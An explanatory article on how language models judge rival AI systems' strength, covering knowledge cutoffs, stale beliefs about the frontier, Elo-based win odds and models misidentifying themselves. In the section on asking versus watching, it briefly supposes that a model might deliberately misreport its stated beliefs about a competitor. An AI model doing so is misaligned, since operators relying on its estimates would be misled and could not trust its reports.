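# How language models estimate the capabilities of rival AI systems and opponents

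## What it means for a model to estimate a rival

A language model is a program that continues a passage of text by computing a probability for every possible next word fragment, picking one, and repeating. Companies now give these models budgets and tools and let them act as agents, and the other party in a negotiation is increasingly a model too. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026) gives the everyday examples of a purchasing agent that controls a budget and a support agent that can approve a refund. An agent that negotiates over budgets or refunds needs some estimate of how strong the other side is. A capability estimate is a model's judgment, either stated or implied by its choices, of how well a system performs a given kind of task.

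Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025 and, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, stays available until November 30, 2026. Google released Gemini 4 Carbon on November 10, 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Suppose that in late November a firm's purchasing agent runs on Sonnet 4.5, and the supplier has just switched its sales agent to Gemini 4 Carbon. The two agents can split the savings on a contract now, or each can write a full bid and let a judge award everything to the better one. The purchasing agent has to decide whether to compete or settle, though its training ended more than a year before its opponent came out.

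Such mismatches are common. TecAdmin lists Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, 2026, with a knowledge cutoff of June 2026 and a retirement date no earlier than November 9, 2027. By then its knowledge will be about seventeen months old. Companies release new rivals much faster than that. The Hindi daily Amar Ujala, in *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), counted 12 models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta between October 7 and November 18, and 44 that they had released in 2026 up to that point.

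### Weights and context

Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that turn an input text into a prediction. The Transparency Hub entry for Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic, 2026) describes the usual two stages: pretraining on large, diverse datasets, which teaches the model language, and then post-training, which makes it a useful assistant. The model also learns facts about the world during training because they help it predict text. For example, learning which chess program beat which helps it predict the next word of an article about chess programs. The weights normally stay fixed after the developer releases the model.

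The knowledge cutoff is the date after which a model's training data contain little or nothing. According to Anthropic's *Models overview*, Sonnet 4.5's training data run through July 2025, but its knowledge is "most extensive and reliable" only through January 2025. Gemini 4 Carbon appeared sixteen months after the first date and twenty-two months after the second, too late for Sonnet 4.5 to have learned about it in training. A model's usable knowledge of a particular subject can stop even earlier, at an effective cutoff that only testing can find.

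The context is everything the model reads before it answers, including the operator's instructions, the conversation so far and any documents someone has added. It can contain information that is only a minute old. If the firm writes in the prompt that the opponent is Gemini 4 Carbon and adds its test results, Sonnet 4.5 can reason from them in that conversation, but its weights don't change and the next conversation starts without those facts. If the firm writes nothing, the model has at best an unfamiliar name and whatever it learned in training about earlier Gemini models, so any estimate has to be extrapolated from those models.

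That extrapolation has to account for a lot of change, because the frontier (the most capable AI systems at a given date) moves quickly. In late 2025 Anthropic presented Sonnet 4.5 as its smartest model for complex agents and coding. By November 2026, PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* was reporting that Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a scorecard that both companies cite. TecAdmin lists the two models' release dates as one day apart.

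### Four questions inside one estimate

When Sonnet 4.5 estimates its chances against an opponent at slightly better than even, the estimate depends on which model it is, which model the opponent is, how strong each is, and what the task is. An error about any of these can make the estimate wrong, and the estimate alone doesn't show where the error is. The model may misidentify itself as an older version or as another company's product. The opponent may give no name or a false one. Even if both models are identified correctly, the information about their strengths may be out of date.

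The task is the easiest of these to overlook. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Claude won all three of its games against GPT-5.2 without a deadline and lost all three with one. Six games is a small sample, but the reversal was complete, so it makes little sense to ask which of the two is stronger without specifying whether there is a deadline.

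A model's bargaining strength varies with its role. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), a study of models haggling in consumer markets, reports large differences in negotiating strength, with larger Qwen models getting better deals both as buyers and as sellers. The choice of the seller's model affected outcomes significantly more than the choice of the buyer's. In *Receiver Decides*, every agent met every other in both roles, once requesting a resource and once holding it, for 1,049 games. This design makes it possible to measure how much of the variation in the amount transferred comes from the requester, the holder and the particular matchup. The same paper cites an earlier game, by Sakhawat and Sadab, in which every model resisted better than it persuaded. A purchasing agent that rates its rival as "strong" therefore also needs to know whether the rival is strong at extracting concessions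 or at refusing them.

A model underrates an opponent when it estimates the opponent's capability on a task to be lower than the measured level. Showing this requires a measurement, because a loss alone is not enough evidence. If the purchasing agent competes with Gemini 4 Carbon and loses, it may have judged the odds correctly and gambled, or rated Carbon correctly and itself too highly.

### Strength, rationality and intentions

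Many experiments on how models regard their opponents measure something other than how strong the models think those opponents are. In *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, Kim (2025) had 28 models play a game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100 and the player closest to two thirds of the average wins. If the others choose at random, the average is about 50 and the best guess is about 33. If the others all guess 33, the best guess is about 22, and so on down to 0, the equilibrium among players who all reason perfectly and know this of each other. A model's guess therefore gives some indication of how many steps of reasoning it expects from the other players. Among the 21 models that Kim classed as distinguishing between kinds of opponent, the median guess was 20 against humans and 0 against other AI models.

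That is a large difference in the rationality the models ascribed, but it is not an estimate of strength, because a system can find the equilibrium of a number game and still write a poor contract bid. Kim's prompts also named no particular AI system for the models to rate.

Payne's simulation is about intentions and willingness to escalate. On each turn, a model assessed its opponent, forecast the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. A model could forecast every step of a rival's escalation without any view on which side would win, and a far more capable rival may still prefer to settle. The purchasing agent needs to judge both Carbon's intentions, which affect whether there will be a contest, and its strength, which affects who would win. But anyone who cites Kim or Payne as evidence that models underrate other AI systems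 needs a further argument.

### From a rating gap to a chance of winning

To decide between competing and settling, the agent has to turn relative strength into a probability. A common tool is the Elo formula, which comes from chess. Put both systems on one common scale, and let the rating gap D be the model's own rating minus its opponent's. The model's chance of winning is then

P = 1/(1 + 10^(-D/400))

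When D is 0, P is one half. The odds are P/(1 − P) = 10^(D/400), so each 400-point increase in D multiplies them by ten.

Suppose Sonnet 4.5 estimates that it is 50 points ahead. Then 10^(-50/400) is about 0.75, and P is 1/1.75, or 0.57. If it is actually 100 points behind, that term is 10^(100/400), or about 1.78, and P is 1/2.78, or 0.36. The 150-point error makes a contest it will probably lose look like one it will probably win, though whether competing is a mistake also depends on the settlement on offer.

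A single rating scale cannot represent every pattern of results. Across all of Payne's games, Claude and GPT-5.2 split their six meetings 3–3, as did GPT-5.2 and Gemini, which would put all three models level on one scale. But Claude beat Gemini 5–1, which corresponds to a gap of about 280 points under the Elo formula. No set of three ratings reproduces all three records. Luck could easily explain this in so few games, but if the pattern persisted over hundreds of games, a rating gap would be the wrong summary. The Elo formula rules out this possibility, while the separate matchup effect in *Receiver Decides* allows for it.

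### Asking, watching and grading

Researchers can ask a model for its estimate of a rival, or infer it from how the model plays or judges outputs, but these methods may give different results.

*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) reports 60 debates on policy motions between pairs drawn from ten models. After each speech, every debater placed a private bet from 0 to 100 on its own victory. The opening bets, placed before a debater had seen any of the other side's arguments, averaged 72.9%. Since each debate has one winner and one loser, calibrated bets would average 50%. Under the Elo formula, a 72.9% chance of winning corresponds to a rating lead of about 170 points, which both sides cannot have at once.

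A good part of this overconfidence probably has a cause other than underrating the opponent. Prasad and Nguyen also had models debate copies of themselves, with a prompt stating that the opponent was equally capable, and the opening bets still averaged 64.1%. A model that accepts that statement can't also rate its opponent below itself. The excess confidence may come from a general tendency to be confident about text the model has just written. When the prompt put the chance of winning at exactly 50%, the average opening bet dropped to 50.0%. That is better calibrated, but the models may only have repeated the number in the prompt.

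A model's stated estimate can also be less accurate than the information inside the model. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) trained linear probes to recover hidden facts, such as an opponent's strategy or a concealed card, in three kinds of game. Linear probes are simple statistical models that read a quantity off a network's internal activity. In four of five tests, the probes were more accurate than the models' own answers. Because a probe could be doing the inference itself, Sobotka and colleagues also trained an equally simple predictor on the raw game information. Its accuracy came close to the probe's only for the opponent's strategy, which can mostly be estimated by counting past moves.

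*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested for a similar mismatch without looking inside the models. If a model's stated probability reflects all the information it has, then also knowing its action should not improve a prediction of the truth. In medical diagnosis tasks, knowing the action improved the prediction in all 16 combinations of model and dataset. It reduced error by 15% on average for Llama 4 Scout and by about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, so the stronger model's stated probabilities were decent summaries of its information. But the tasks did not involve opponents, and Yamin and colleagues concede that their tests would not rule out deliberate misreporting, which seems a more serious concern when a model is answering questions about a competitor.

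An observer can infer a model's estimate from how it plays, without relying on what the model reports. If an agent turns down 45% of a prize to compete for all of it, it must think its chance of winning is above 45%, provided that it maximizes its expected payoff. Current models often don't. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), five frontier models played 15,000 negotiations against each other and accepted deals that left them worse off than no deal. The paper attributes this to training that rewards agreeableness, so those acceptances are not good evidence that the models thought their counterparties were strong.

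Bad play is weak evidence that a model misjudged its opponent, because models can fail to act on what they believe about the other side. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents their negotiating partner's preferences. The agents modeled those preferences accurately and early in their reasoning, but the informed side did not reliably get better terms, and opening offers heavily influenced the final agreements. Sobotka and colleagues found that, in repeated two-player games, a model would have earned a higher payoff in about 95% of games by playing the best response to the belief decoded from its internals.

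Differences in prompt wording can also make it hard to compare a model's stated beliefs with its play. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) describes an experiment in which models gave an action and, in a separate call, a belief at the same point in a game. The experiment tested whether the action was the best response to the stated belief. Where actions responded to the state of the game, agreement exceeded chance by 0.19 for Qwen and 0.17 for Mistral, but was slightly below chance for OLMo. Some of the mismatch may be due to the prompts, since the belief prompt assumed an opponent that no one can exploit and the action prompt described no opponent.

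In grading, a researcher shows a model finished answers from several systems, has it score them, and ranks the systems by their scores. Developers already use models as graders for other purposes. For example, Anthropic had another Claude model grade Sonnet 5.5's answers to 1,350 pairs of political requests. But a grade describes a particular text rather than the capability of the system that wrote it. The grader may react to a name attached to the text, favor the style of its own model family, or give too little credit to work it cannot check. Even a correct ranking of written bids would not show how well the same systems haggle against a deadline. The purchasing agent also cannot use this method until Gemini 4 Carbon has sent it something to grade.

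## Knowledge cutoffs and stale beliefs about the strongest systems

*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "effective cutoff". For a source that changes over time, such as Wikipedia, it is the date of the version that a model's knowledge matches most closely. This date can differ from the cutoff the developer states, and it can vary by subject. A model could report the election results of late 2024 correctly and still treat an AI system from 2023 as the leader of the field.

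To find that date, Cheng and colleagues took 5,000 of the most heavily edited Wikipedia pages, collected a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured how well a range of open models predicted the text. Their measure was perplexity. If a model gives probability p_i to the i-th of N word fragments, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p_i)

A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely fragments. A model that learned from the March 2020 version of the page on Liverpool should predict that wording better than the wording of 2018 or 2022. The effective cutoff is therefore the month with the lowest average perplexity.

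For some models the two dates agreed. GPT-J, GPT-Neo and Pythia were all trained on the Pile, a public dataset with a Wikipedia copy from March 2020, and their perplexity was lowest on text from that month. RedPajama's training data included a Wikipedia copy from 2023, yet its perplexity was lowest on text from mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues found that over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in those data were versions from before 2023. Web crawls had collected old copies from other sites, and the software that removes duplicates had missed many of them, sometimes because two copies differed only in their spacing.

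Comparing the two versions of Pythia is close to an experiment. One was trained on the Pile, which deliberately includes its March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times. In the other, whose developers removed duplicates from the data, the sharp minimum disappeared and the effective cutoff moved earlier. The effective cutoff therefore depends on how many copies of a version are in the data, as well as on whether the newest version is there at all.

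On New York Times articles grouped by month of publication, by contrast, perplexity began to rise in early 2020, just when the models' web data ended. A news article rarely changes after publication, so the training data seldom includes outdated versions of it. Claims about which AI system is strongest are more like the Wikipedia pages, because pages that call a system the best stay online after a rival overtakes it. A model's knowledge of which system leads is therefore probably older than its knowledge of events. Cheng and colleagues did not test this inference, and the models they did test are several years old.

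### Are the final months thin?

Old copies are one reason for an early effective cutoff. Another may be that people keep writing about a period for years afterward. If a developer stops collecting data in June, people have had a year to review and compare the systems released the previous summer, but the data may contain little more than a launch announcement for a system released in May. The last months before any cutoff would then be thinly covered, and the model would place the present too early.

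In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) built 20,148 questions from Wikipedia tables, each with at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. Llama 2's training data run to September 2022, but the model scored highest against the answers for 2019. Zhao and colleagues speculated that the data cover recent years less, but left testing this to future work. Their results suggest that thin coverage is not the whole explanation. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on questions with 2022 answers raised its score for that year by up to 62% in relative terms, even though the test questions came from different Wikipedia pages, so the model must already have contained a good deal of newer knowledge that it did not use by default.

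Verb tense gives a more direct measure of what year a model treats as the present. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) gave models the words "In 2021 there", varying the year, and recorded whether a past form such as "was" or a present or future form such as "will" was the likelier next word. The first year for which the present or future form is likelier is in effect the model's present. For 13 models that had not gone through post-training, this year fell one or two years before the end of the training data for eight, in the same year for four, and a year after it for one. The average error was 0.85 years, compared with 2.71 for the perplexity method.

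The same experiments show that a developer can change the year a model treats as the present. For the smaller OLMo 2 model, that year was 2021 after a first stage of training on general web text and 2023 after a second stage on a smaller curated mix. Counts of which years and tenses occur together in the two datasets shifted in the same direction, so the year seems to depend on the mix of text in training.

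The evidence for current models comes from finance. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) compiled *FinCutBench*, which has 200 multiple-choice questions for each month from January 2023 to September 2026, all about facts that became public that month. They fitted each model's monthly accuracy with a curve made up of a high plateau, a linear decline and a low plateau. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 37.0% on questions about January 2025 to 27.2% on those about February, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy declined more gradually, from October 2025 to June 2026, the month that Anthropic states as its cutoff. The questions do not seem to have become harder over that time, because four older Qwen models that could not know any of the answers stayed near 25% throughout.

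Coverage of the final months is thin in some models but not in others, and eight months is a long time in a field that changes this fast. The effective cutoff also varies by topic within one model. Haiku 5.5 reached its low level in March 2026 on questions about market movements, but not until August on questions about the economy and policy. Its cutoff for AI news may differ from both.

Stated cutoffs can also be too early. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* reports that a model's knowledge may extend a few months past the stated date, and Li and colleagues found an example in GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gives the model's cutoff as February 16, 2026, but the model's accuracy didn't reach the low plateau until June. Resampling the questions puts that date anywhere from March to June, so the model's knowledge could extend only slightly past the stated cutoff.

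### What models say about their own cutoffs

The perplexity method needs a model's probabilities for each word fragment, which most companies do not provide for their commercial models. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) therefore used only the models' answers to 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, about seven for each week. The researchers chose questions that nobody could have answered reliably in advance. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with the reference answer, and a statistical procedure searched the scores, in date order, for points where the average changed abruptly. The researchers also asked each model for its own cutoff.

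| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |

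Of the 23 models for which the full results list both a developer's cutoff date and the model's own answer, 17 gave an earlier date than their developer, six gave the same month, and none gave a later one. Sparse training data about the final months before a cutoff would produce this pattern if a model's answer depends on how much it learned about each period. But a model may also repeat a date from its post-training or from older text about other models, and the gap of almost three years for gpt-oss-120b seems too large for sparse data to explain.

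Sonnet 4's average score was 1.25 up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the first drop may mark the end of an initial round of training, with more selective updates later. That seems doubtful, because the scores of a dozen other models in their results, from companies including Amazon, Google, Meta and Mistral, also drop in February 2023, and so many companies are unlikely to have ended a training stage in the same month. A change in the questions around that date, or in web data that the companies share, seems more likely.

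Refusals also complicate the scores, because a refusal earns nothing even if the model could have answered correctly. Sonnet 4 declined 47% of the questions in its middle period. After its last drop it declined 95%, while gpt-oss-120b declined 32% and answered the rest. Continuing to answer is more dangerous when an agent is estimating a rival's capabilities, because it produces confident answers from outdated information.

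### Adding up the staleness

When a model uses only what it learned in training, the age of its knowledge has three parts: the months before the cutoff that its training data covers sparsely, the delay between the cutoff and the release, and the time since the release.

The delay between a model's training cutoff and its release has become shorter. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) lists a cutoff of June 2024 for o3 and September 2024 for GPT-5. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5 in August 2025, ten and eleven months after their cutoffs. GPT-5 could not have learned of its own release in training, and it has said that its own name is not real. The delay was about four months for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives a cutoff of June 2026 and a release date of September 1, a delay of two months.

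Time in service now makes up most of the period between a model's training cutoff and its retirement. Anthropic promises not to retire Fable 5.1 before September 1, 2027, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists June 9, 2027 as the earliest retirement date for Fable 5, which has a January 2026 cutoff. Replacing a model with its successor doesn't always bring newer knowledge. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives the same end date, January 2026, for Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Fable 5.2 came out in November 2026 with the same June cutoff as Fable 5.1, so it did not learn about Fable 5.1's release in training.

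The table shows the total number of months for the purchasing agent from the earlier example, which runs on Sonnet 4.5 in late November 2026, and for the two Fable models on the first day Anthropic might retire them.

| Model and date | Thin months | Delay before release | Time in service | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, late November 2026 | 6 | 2 | 14 | 22 |
| Fable 5, June 2027 | 0 | 4 | 12 | 16 |
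| Fable 5.1, September 2027 | 0 | 2 | 12 | 14 |

The gap is zero for each Fable model because Anthropic gives the same month for the end of its training data and the end of its reliable knowledge. Haiku 5.5's slow decline suggests that the real gaps may be longer.

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives a rough measure of how much progress a model misses in that time. It is published by Epoch AI, a research organization, and combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. The top score rose from 154.7 in December 2025 (GPT-5.2 Pro) to 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra), which is 12.3 points in nine months, or about 16 a year. Epoch re-estimates older scores as it adds data, which can move them by about a point, so the yearly figure could be between 15 and 18. At that pace, Fable 5.1's knowledge of the top score would be about 19 points out of date on its earliest retirement date,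 and Sonnet 4.5's is about 30 points out of date now. The Sonnet 4.5 figure is rougher because it applies a nine-month pace to a much longer period.

The effect of staleness looks larger when measured in task horizons. A model's task horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. If horizons double every d months, they grow by a factor of 2^(S/d) over S months of staleness. With a doubling time of four months, they grow by a factor of 8 in twelve months, about 11 in fourteen, and about 45 in twenty-two. These figures depend heavily on d. If horizons doubled every six months, the twelve-month factor would be 4.

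Neither scale converts into a chance of winning. Epoch's points come from benchmarks run on each model separately, not from games between players, as Elo ratings do. An agent that can handle tasks eight times as long may be far better at writing a long bid but no better at haggling over a price.

The figures also describe the frontier, and a given opponent may be well behind it. An error about the opponent also does not carry over in full to the rating gap. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 eight months after the model's reliable knowledge ends. If the model assumes it is about as strong as the best systems it has read about, it may underrate both itself and its opponent, and the two errors partly cancel.

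### Can a model extrapolate?

A model with old knowledge doesn't have to make an old estimate. If it knows that the date is November 2026 and that its own information ends in early 2025, it can reason that stronger systems have appeared since. In its simplest form, the estimate is

current frontier = C + r × S

where C is the strength of the best system the model knows about, r is the yearly rate of progress, and S is the number of years since its knowledge ends. This is a good objection to any argument that goes straight from an old cutoff to underrating. People do the same when they return from a long trip and assume that prices have gone up.

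Some of the financial evidence supports it. Li and colleagues asked models to recall companies' quarterly earnings per share, and separately to forecast them from the previous four quarters' accounts and the company's own guidance. GPT-5.6 Sol recalled 87% of the figures from before its knowledge declined and 31% of those from after. Its forecasts also became less accurate in the later period, but so did those of an older Qwen model that knew neither period, and the two declines did not differ significantly. Not remembering the answer evidently did little harm when the prompt contained recent data. But the models were forecasting only one quarter ahead from up-to-date figures, while the purchasing agent would have to forecast almost two years ahead from whatever it learned in training.

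The agent needs S for that, and S depends on both the current date and the agent's own cutoff. Without a date in the prompt, the agent has to rely on the sense of "now" from its training, which can be strange. *Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes its title from a question that GPT-4.1 answered with "Yes". A person would take "December" to mean the most recent one, but the model did not. If an agent assumes that the present is roughly where its knowledge ends, it will estimate S as close to zero and add nothing for progress.

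Putting the date in the prompt fixes part of this. Van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned a small OLMo 2 model to expect the current year in its instructions, then gave it 351 years between 1900 and 2250. It stated the right year 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses shifted to match in only 1.7% of cases. Qwen3.5-27B, a larger and newer model, stated every year correctly and shifted its tenses for 53.3% of them. So a model can repeat the date it is given while other parts of its processing still use the old one. It is unclear whether this affects estimates of AI progress, since choosing between "was" and "will" is very different from judging a competitor, and many of the test years were implausible as current dates. A model may also reject the date, as Gemini 3 has done.

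A model that places its cutoff too early can err in the other direction and overrate its rivals. Sonnet 4 reports a cutoff of April 2024, but its measured knowledge runs to December 2024. If it were told the correct date and extrapolated from its reported cutoff, it would add eight extra months of progress to the best system it knows about. At 16 points a year on Epoch's scale, that would overrate the frontier by about 11 points. For gpt-oss-120b, the excess would be two years. An early self-reported cutoff is therefore weak evidence that a model underrates its rivals, and if the model extrapolates, it is evidence that the model overrates them.

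The rate r can also be wrong, because the model has to take it from the period before its cutoff. If the model assumes that task horizons double every eight months when they actually double every four, it will multiply its old estimate by 2.8 for a year of staleness instead of by eight, which is still more accurate than assuming no change.

A harder question is whether a model extrapolates without being asked to. Llama 2 had learned newer facts than the ones it used by default, and it used them only after fine-tuning or when the prompt named the year. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and today's models reason at much greater length before they answer, so they may well do better. But the experiments described here tested knowledge of news, Wikipedia tables and markets, not of AI systems. A more direct test would ask current models to name the strongest AI system, or to choose one for a job, with and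 without the date in the prompt. A model that extrapolates properly should answer that the strongest system is probably missing from its training data.

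## Models that mistake which model they are

To judge a contest with a rival, a model has to estimate its own capabilities as well as the rival's, and for that it needs to identify which model it is. A model that makes an identity error, meaning it is wrong about its own name, version or family, could therefore misjudge the contest even if it extrapolated perfectly from old data to the current frontier.

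For a language model, stating its name, knowing what the named version can do, and recognizing its own writing are separate abilities. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-5 reliably identified itself as a GPT model. But when it saw "gpt-5" in a list of possible authors, it reasoned that this model "isn't released yet, so that's not real".

### Where a model's name comes from

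A model computes with its weights but does not receive them as input, so it cannot read them to find out which model it is. Its answer to "Who are you?" depends on what its training made likely.

Pretraining often makes a model likely to misidentify itself. The developer collects the text before releasing the model and may not have chosen a name by then. The public starts writing about the model under its final name only after the release, so the pretraining data mostly describe its predecessors.

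The data also contain the outputs of other models. If enough web pages reproduce conversations with ChatGPT, "I am ChatGPT" becomes a normal answer to "Which model are you?" Some developers deliberately train on a rival's outputs, which is called distillation. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, found traces of this in writing style. Claude Fable 5.2 attributed 93% of the texts by Kimi K2.5 to that model's real developer, Moonshot, but attributed at least 89% of those by the later Kimi K3 to Claude. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of distilling Claude. Training that passes on Claude's habits could also teach a model to call itself Claude, though a shared style doesn't show that Kimi K3 mistakes itself for Claude.

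Post-training can teach a model its correct name. Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, once appeared to name OpenAI as its developer and sent a user to OpenAI's developer site. When researchers tested it in 2024, it answered every identity question with the same short statement naming iFlytek. An operator can also put the name in the prompt. But learning a name doesn't give a model any test results, so a model trained to say "I am Spark" may have very little information about what Spark can do.

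An outsider can often identify a model more reliably than the model can identify itself. *Forty Questions* (2026) correctly identified which of 94 models it was testing 92.5% of the time, using forty one-word answers to questions such as "Name a color". The method compares the answers with a record of what each model usually says, and a model has no such record when it is asked "Who are you?"

### Wrong names and wrong developers

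Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, made the first systematic study of these errors. They distinguished six types:

- self-identification: the model gives another model's name
- reference: it offers another service's links or documentation as its own
- capabilities: it claims abilities that belong to another model
- profile: it describes its version, purpose or background wrongly
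- relationship: it claims a false tie to a company
- creation: it names the wrong developer

One study asked each of 27 models up to 77 questions, including questions in Chinese for models from English-speaking countries and in English for models from Chinese-speaking ones. Testing stopped once a model gave a confused answer about its identity, which seven models (26%) did. Fewer would probably have counted as confused if each had been asked one plain question in its main language, because a single confused answer was enough. Naming the wrong developer made up 63% of the errors, while wrong names and wrong links were rare.

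To find the cause, Li, Zhuang and colleagues compared each confused model's part-of-speech frequencies with those of the model it claimed to be. The patterns differed, so they concluded that the confused models were not copies and that the errors were hallucinations. The comparison is decent evidence against a relabeled copy, but it does not rule out that a model learned the false name from another model's outputs. Calling the errors hallucinations also describes them more than it explains them. A better explanation, which the paper also offers, is that developers had not fine-tuned the models to state who they are, so the models relied on patterns from pretraining. None of the four fine-tuned models in the study made an identity error, though all four were versions of Llama 2.

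Some models still misidentify their developer. *Just Ask* (2026) found that 11 of 41 models (26.8%) claimed to come from another developer, most often OpenAI. In *STEMMA* (2026), which used adversarial prompts, models that named the wrong developer mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The rate in *Just Ask* is close to the one from 2024, but the models and prompts were different, so the similarity is little evidence of whether developers have made progress.

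### The right family but the wrong version

Models from the best-known developers usually identify their own model family correctly. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) tested o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, all of which reason before answering. They named the right family in 314 of 320 trials but never gave their exact model name. In one trial, o4-mini called itself Claude Instant. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which do not reason first, did not identify themselves clearly.

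Bai and colleagues found much the same when they asked ten models "Who are you?" ten times each. Nine models named the right family every time, while GLM-4.5, from the Chinese company Zhipu, called itself Claude in half its runs. However, the grader accepted any member of the GPT family as a correct answer from GPT-5, so GPT-5 could have called itself GPT-4 every time and still scored 100%. That would be a serious error for an agent that has to estimate its own strength.

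When a model gets its version wrong, it will probably name an older one, because pretraining can't teach it about versions that came later. Li, Zhuang and colleagues collected reports of this, including two in which GPT-4 identified itself as GPT-3 and as GPT-3.5. These anecdotes don't show how often models make this mistake.

Even a model that knows its full name may misinterpret it. In the reasoning traces that Bai and colleagues examined, models treated "mini" and "flash" as signs of weakness. One model reasoned that a flash model might put speed ahead of depth, and others dismissed GPT-4.1 mini as less sophisticated. A mini model is usually weaker than the full-sized model of its own generation, but it can outperform an older full-sized model. On Arena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two models' answers, GPT-4.1 mini had 1382 points in March 2026 and the older, full-sized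 GPT-4o had 1345. A new mini model that infers its strength from its name could therefore rate itself below an older model that it outperforms.

### Recognizing one's own text

A model that can recognize its own text could also find out which model it is by reading samples from several named models and seeing which look like its own work. The main experiment in *Know Thyself?* suggests that models from 2025 could not do this.

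Bai and colleagues tested ten models, three from OpenAI (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5) and one from each of seven other developers (Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4, Kimi K2, DeepSeek V3, Qwen3 235B and GLM-4.5). Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, on topics such as remote work and renewable energy. Every model then read every text twice, once to say whether it was the author and once to pick the author from a list of the ten models.

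Always answering "no" to the yes-or-no question would be right 90% of the time, but the average accuracy was 82.1% on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones. The lowest score on the long texts, 11.4%, is close to the 10% a model would get by claiming every text. DeepSeek, Qwen, GPT-5 and Grok almost never claimed a text. Some of this may be caution, since GPT-5 reasoned in one case that it should not claim authorship without being certain. GLM claimed nearly half of all the texts. Bai and colleagues suggest that it mistook itself for Claude, associated Claude with good writing, and so claimed whatever was well written.

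When the models had to pick the author from ten names, they did about as well as chance, which is 10%. The paper reports accuracies of 10.3% and 10.9%, but the higher figure is for the long texts in its introduction and for the short ones in its results section. The significance tests in its appendix match the introduction. They also appear to be based on 1,000 guesses at each length, although the paper reports 10,000. With 10,000 independent guesses, 10.9% would be three standard errors above chance. But the guesses were not independent, because all ten models read the same texts, and an advantage of less than one percentage point would be useless in practice.

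The guesses also heavily favored GPT and Claude models, which wrote 40% of the texts but received 94.0% of the guesses on the short texts and 97.7% on the long ones. Only five models named themselves on the short texts, and only four on the long ones. This pattern could explain the accuracy by itself, since a model that always answered "GPT-4.1" would be right exactly 10% of the time. The models may have noticed differences in style and still chosen a famous name, so the result doesn't show that the texts were impossible to tell apart.

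In their reasoning traces, GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and GLM often ranked GPT, Claude and Gemini as top-tier and credited them with high-quality writing. They also got details of style wrong. For example, GPT-5 attributed one text to Claude because it contained the phrase "not merely", but the text was by Gemini, which used that phrase more than any other model in the study.

Bai and colleagues then told the models that one of the ten had written the text. This hint barely helped, which they took as evidence of a fundamental limit. But the hint was a weak test of that. When the models had to pick an author, they had already seen the same ten names without the hint. In the yes-or-no task the names were new information, but the prompt didn't say which one belonged to the model reading it, so the list wouldn't help GPT-5 if it thought "gpt-5" was a fake name.

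Other studies have found that models can recognize their own text. St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) showed in *Self-Generated Text Recognition* that much of the disagreement between studies comes from how researchers pose the question. They tested 21 models, which were generally more accurate when comparing their own text with another model's than when judging a single text.

When a model compared its own text with another model's, its accuracy also depended on their relative Arena ratings. It averaged about 60% when the two were rated equally, and rose by about 15 percentage points for every 100 points the model was rated above the other. On that trend, a model rated about 66 points below the other would do no better than chance, and one rated further below would claim the other model's text more often than its own.

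Models probably make this mistake because they tend to claim whichever text they think is better. Most models that were good at picking out their own text also rated it higher when asked about quality. Against a stronger opponent, this habit leads a model to claim its opponent's work. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because when the texts had equal ratings, 17 of the 23 model configurations tested still picked out their own clearly more often than chance.

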